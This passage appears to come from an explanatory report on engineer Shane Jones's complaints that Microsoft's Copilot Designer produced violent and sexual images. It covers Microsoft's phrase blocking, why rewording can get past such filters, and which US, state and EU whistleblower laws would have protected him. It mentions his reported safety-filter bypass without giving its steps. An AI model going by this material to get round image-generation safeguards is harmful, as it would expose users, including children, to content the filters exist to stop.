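By March 8, two days after the letters, Microsoft had changed Copilot Designer. CNBC found that the tool now blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). It also refused to make pictures of children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles. People who entered a blocked prompt saw a warning that repeated violations could lead to suspension. Microsoft told CNBC that it was adding controls to "strengthen our safety filters and mitigate misuse of the system".

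The prompt "car accident" still produced violent pictures when CNBC tried it, including bodies with "mutated faces", according to Neowin. CNBC also got Copilot Designer to show Elsa from *Frozen* in front of wrecked buildings.

Blocking a phrase is quick and reliably stops that exact request. It does not change what the model has learned, so a user who asks for the same subject in other words may get the same pictures. The OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023) reports that Microsoft had already blocked certain terms in November 2023, after people used the tool to make offensive images in Disney's style. Four months later, CNBC could still produce a Disney character.

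Blocking prompts also suits deliberate misuse better than the problem Jones had described to the FTC. A person who typed "pro choice" and got a picture of a demon was not misusing the tool, but after the change the same prompt brought a warning about suspension. Campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate could no longer use an ordinary phrase in their prompts. Microsoft also could not block many more prompts this way, because almost any innocent prompt might occasionally produce a bad picture. It would need to check the finished images more strictly or change the model.

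Jones had asked the board to compare Microsoft's conduct with Google's. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot had produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. After a public outcry, Google suspended only Gemini's ability to make images of people, though The Decoder wrote that it had taken its image generator offline. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, addressed the problem in a memo to staff.

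Google's response went further than blocking phrases but stopped short of withdrawing the product. The same step at Microsoft would have stopped Copilot Designer from producing images of women in lingerie, whatever the prompt, though perhaps not images of demons. It would also have removed one of the main uses of an image generator. The companies also faced different pressure. Gemini's users could see its fault and were posting many examples on social media, while Copilot Designer's faults were intermittent and became widely known mainly through one employee.

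### What became of the requests

Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer. AIWI found no public information on whether the FTC or the board had acted on any of Jones's requests. FTC settlements and formal complaints are normally public, so the agency probably brought no case, but either it or the board could have investigated privately.

AIWI also writes that prompts like the ones Jones reported no longer produce such images. That fits the phrases Microsoft blocked, but CNBC still got such images from the prompt "car accident" on March 8, and AIWI cites no later test.

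It is also unclear whether Microsoft changed the Designer app's age rating. Microsoft still offers the app through Apple's and Google's stores, and it limits the AI features to people who meet an age requirement that varies by region. That restriction partly addresses what Jones wanted. But Microsoft doesn't give the app's store rating on its help page, and AIWI records no change from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

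The model has changed more clearly. In November 2025, DALL-E 3 was still one of three models that users could choose in Bing Image Creator, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena*. By 2026 the default was Microsoft's own MAI Image 2.5, according to the division's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*. Microsoft does not name the model behind the separate Designer app on its help page.

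Microsoft now uses its own model as the default in Bing Image Creator, so it can no longer refer complaints about the tool's usual output to OpenAI. It says it trained its models on "clean, traceable, enterprise-grade data", which sounds like the fix Jones urged OpenAI to make in December 2023. But it does not explain whether "clean" means free of harmful pictures or free of copyright problems, and its announcement gives figures for cost, speed and use but not for harmful images.

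## Legal protection for an engineer who reports an AI product

In January 2024 GeekWire asked Jones whether he considered himself a whistleblower and whether he would seek legal protection as one if necessary. He said yes to both. He probably had little protection available. As LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains, no federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies by default. They depend on a mix of laws for particular industries and subjects, state statutes and court decisions.

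Several facts counted against Jones under those laws. He had the title of lead, and some employment rights exclude supervisors. The pictures he complained about were disturbing but not plainly illegal. He also posted publicly in December 2023, before writing to any official.

Microsoft is not known to have punished Jones. According to AIWI, he still works there, now as a principal software engineering manager, and still tests AI products in his spare time. OpenAI later thanked him for the Morse code finding. AIWI's case notes leave the entry for "consequences faced" blank and mention no known legal support. The notes draw on public information, so they could easily omit a bad performance review or a lost promotion.

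Whistleblower laws mostly compensate people for retaliation, and the only publicly known act against Jones is the demand that he delete his post. It is therefore more useful to ask how most of these laws would have applied if Microsoft had fired him.

### The law in early 2024

The table sets out the laws that came closest to his situation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the US financial markets regulator.

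| Law | Who it covers | What they must report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, fraud against shareholders, or a breach of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company who can investigate |
| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Individuals who report to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | The SEC |
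| Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (2008) | Employees of companies that make, distribute or sell consumer products | Breaches of the laws that the Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces | The employer, the federal government or a state attorney general |
| National Labor Relations Act (1935) | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors | No report needed, but employees must act together over pay or working conditions | Anyone, including the public |
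| Washington State court decisions | Employees who lose their jobs | Misconduct by the employer that offends a clear public policy | No fixed list, but the way of reporting must be reasonable |

Jones met two of the three conditions of Sarbanes-Oxley, because Microsoft is a listed company and he wrote to his managers, members of Congress and a federal agency. He had difficulty meeting the third, which concerns the subject of the disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the act may protect staff of listed companies with AI products if their disclosure involves securities fraud, shareholder fraud or SEC rules. Jones mainly accused Microsoft of misleading parents and teachers, not investors.

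Jones could have argued that the marketing was wire fraud, which the act also lists. A Labor Department review board ruled in 2011 that the fraud need not be against shareholders, though some courts have disagreed. The argument would have been weak, because wire fraud means a scheme to get money or property by deception, and Copilot Designer was free to use. It might still have succeeded, because an employee needs only a reasonable belief that the law was broken.

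Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation does not appear to have covered Jones. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it applies only to people who have reported to the SEC, and he is not known to have done so. The act also lets the SEC pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, but the FTC has no such programme.

The product safety law covers consumer products, which it defines as "articles" for personal or household use. That clearly includes software inside a physical product such as a heater, but it is much less clear whether it includes an image generator that people use through a website. Jones would probably have failed even if a court had accepted that software was an article, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with death, injury and illness, and a picture of a woman in lingerie does not cause physical injury.

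No general federal statute protected or rewarded people who reported consumer deception to the FTC. Congress had made an exception for finance in 2010, so an engineer who reported a misleading loan app had federal protection that Jones lacked. Representative Jan Schakowsky introduced a bill in 2021 to protect and pay FTC whistleblowers, but Congress did not pass it. Federal criminal law forbids retaliation against someone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal crime, but deceptive marketing under the FTC's statute is a civil matter.

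State law gave Jones his best chance of legal protection. Washington's courts let employees sue if an employer fires them for reporting misconduct. The state's Consumer Protection Act, which bans deceptive practices, would have supplied the public policy such a suit needs. The courts also look at how serious the misconduct was and whether the employee reported it reasonably. Going to his managers first and keeping the details of the bypass out of his public letters would both have helped Jones.

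This protection applies only to dismissal. In 1997 the state's Supreme Court refused to extend it to an employee whose employer had transferred her. LawAI points out that even with a lawyer's help, whistleblowers also often cannot predict how a court will apply such doctrines to their case.

Jones would have had more legal protection in California, where the general whistleblower statute protects employees from any retaliation for reporting a suspected violation of any law to the government or inside the company. His letter to the FTC would probably have qualified, since he had reasonable grounds to think the marketing was deceptive. But the statute almost certainly did not apply to him, because he worked for a company based in Washington State and wrote to that state's politicians as his own representatives.

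### Whether he could have challenged the order to delete his post

Most of these laws would not have helped Jones challenge the order to delete his post, because he complied and kept his job. But the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to interfere with protected activity, so an order to delete a protected post can be unlawful even if nobody is fired.

The post probably was not protected. Jones wrote it alone and said it gave his personal opinions, whereas the act protects employees who act together or try to start group action. More importantly, the post was about public safety, not about anyone's working conditions. His January letter came closer to being protected, because he asked for a reporting system that AI employees could use without fear of retaliation. But he wrote that letter after he deleted the post.

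Jones's title of "lead" does not by itself make him a supervisor under the act, which defines supervisors by what they do, such as using independent judgment to hire, discipline or direct other employees. A lead may do all of these things or none, and the public record does not show which Jones did.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that imposing a silencing agreement violates the SEC's Rule 21F-17, even if the agreement silences no one. One case in fiscal year 2024 led to an $18 million penalty. But the rule protects communication with the SEC about securities law, and a demand to take down a letter to OpenAI's board posted on LinkedIn does not stop anyone from contacting the SEC.

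A 2013 Washington statute also forbids employers from making employees change settings that affect who can see the contents of their personal social media accounts. Deleting a post is not a change of settings, though it has a similar effect, and a court would probably have read the words literally. The constitutional right to free speech would not have helped either, because it restrains the government, not private employers.

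On the known facts, Jones had no good legal way to challenge the order. That might change if evidence emerged that Microsoft had also told him not to contact officials.

### State laws since 2024

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the best-known state law on AI whistleblowers, but it would not have covered Jones. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing used to train them. It protects employees who report a breach of the law's own transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk, which Sayidali and colleagues note means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The unwanted lingerie pictures Jones reported would not meet that threshold, however many there were.

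Jones's role would also have disqualified him. The enacted law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and he tested Copilot Designer in his own time. LawAI praised an earlier version for including contractors and unpaid advisers, but late amendments narrowed eligibility, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

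Some general state laws are broader than this AI law. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. New York has a similar test. Jones could have argued that violent and sexual pictures endangered children who used the tool. The argument would have been stronger if he could have proven a pattern rather than occasional bad images, but he had no failure rate to show one.

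In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Her office can act on fraud and other illegal conduct, so it could handle a complaint about misleading marketing. The portal is fairly close to the government reporting system Jones asked for, though only in one state. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents quickly.

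### The federal proposals

Jones would have had much stronger protection under the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025. The bill protects reports of two kinds of "AI violation". One is a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The other is any violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI.

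The second part of the bill matters more for a case like this than the danger test, which gets most of the discussion. Deceptive marketing violates federal law whether or not it endangers anyone. An employee who reasonably believed that Microsoft had given an AI tool a misleading age rating could report that to the FTC, and the bill would protect them even if they were wrong.

The bill's language covers the bypass less well. Jones called it a vulnerability, but the bill uses "AI security vulnerability" for a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology, and someone who gets a violent picture out of an image generator has not stolen the model.

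Microsoft might have relied on the bill's exclusion for everyday commercial products with built-in AI, for which the bill gives word processors and map navigation as examples. Copilot Designer fits that description poorly, because its whole purpose was to make images with AI. The exclusion also applies only to the bill's term "artificial system", while the bill's definition of AI separately includes techniques such as machine learning. A company could still argue more strongly for the exclusion if the same generator were part of a word processor, even though it would produce the same images.

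Under the bill, a report may go to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, or others at the company with authority to act. Jones's letters to the FTC and the senators meet this requirement, and his letter to Microsoft's board probably does too, if directors count as working for the company. His LinkedIn post and his report to OpenAI, which was not his employer, do not.

An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and damages. They would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. No employment contract could waive these rights.

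The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the protections a better chance of a vote.

A rival proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would give someone like Jones much less protection. It covers only reports of violations of "federal AI law", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The ban on deceptive marketing applies to every industry, so a company could argue that the ban is not AI law. For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically target AI model development. That could affect parts of SB 53, but the draft expressly preserves general laws and court-made remedies,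 including the Washington doctrine that was Jones's best hope of protection.

### European law

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of listed EU laws. Since August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. That addition would do little to protect an engineer who reported pictures like those Jones reported. The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images, for example, but it has no general rule against an image generator answering an innocent prompt with a sexualised or violent picture.

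The directive's older provisions on consumer protection would be more useful. They cover the EU's ban on misleading commercial practices, so a Microsoft engineer in Dublin could have reported a misleading age rating in 2024. The engineer would have had to show that the information came from a work-related context, which Microsoft could have disputed if the engineer had done all the testing at home. What Jones learned from managers about how Microsoft handled his reports would easily meet that condition.

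Unlike the American bill, the directive can protect people who disclose a problem publicly. They must usually report to an authority first and wait, normally up to three months, for appropriate action. They may skip this if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that an authority would not deal with the matter properly. Jones posted 13 days after his first internal report and had not yet contacted any authority, so he would have had to rely on one of these exceptions. A disputed bypass in an image generator would have been a weak basis for claiming imminent danger.

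### How broad protection should be

The main argument for broad protection is that employees see problems first. Stacey Lee, a professor of law and ethics at Johns Hopkins, told Axios that whistleblowers are "our early-warning system". Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly said in a statement published by the Office of Senator Coons (2025) that employees have firsthand knowledge of practices that may put the public at risk. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented a group of AI company employees who called in June 2024 for a "right to warn" the public. He compared this right to having fire alarms in schools, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

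Jones's case supports this argument even though anyone with a Microsoft account could have found the pictures, and journalists did. An outsider could not have found out that managers had seen them and kept the product's age rating anyway, and under consumer law, what the company knew can matter as much as the defect.

The most developed argument against broad protection concerns confidentiality. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, support the Senate bill but warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors. They consider the bill's limits sensible but accept that it will probably not protect disclosures to the media or concerns about highly speculative harms. Federal law already gives some immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

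This concern is serious for an engineer who knows how a frontier model was trained. It barely applies to Jones's public letters, which described the output of a free product and did not explain how to perform the bypass.

Broad protection would also cover more weak and mistaken reports. Jones's evidence was mixed. He had asked for much of what some of his prompts produced, and both companies denied that his bypass worked. A test of reasonable belief would protect employees who make honest mistakes, and they should not lose their jobs for being wrong about something that looked dangerous. The test does less to screen out trivial complaints, which is a good reason to keep the words "substantial and specific" in any test that does not require a breach of law.

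Regulators could also receive more reports than they can handle. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, more than half of them from two people. Yet the programme has been productive. By Bullock and Arnold's count, it has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012. Overload is also a better argument against paying for tips than against job protection, because a law can forbid Microsoft to fire someone for writing to the FTC without requiring the FTC to investigate the letter.

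Several proposals would widen the Senate bill. AIWI wants it to cover breaches of state AI laws. Sophie Luskin argues in Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the bill should cover a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols. That might have helped Jones if he could have shown that Microsoft broke its responsible AI rules. Sayidali and colleagues want the bill to cover unpaid outside testers. As written, it would not protect someone who ran the same tests as Jones but did not work for Microsoft, and the company could close their account.

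The hardest choice is whether to protect people who go public. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that protection should depend on the warning itself rather than the channel used to deliver it. LawAI suggests that lawmakers worried about trade secrets could protect only reports to a designated government office. A compromise would protect a public statement if it revealed nothing confidential and the employer had already rejected the report. Jones would have had a fair claim under such a rule, because Microsoft's security team had closed his case two weeks before he posted.
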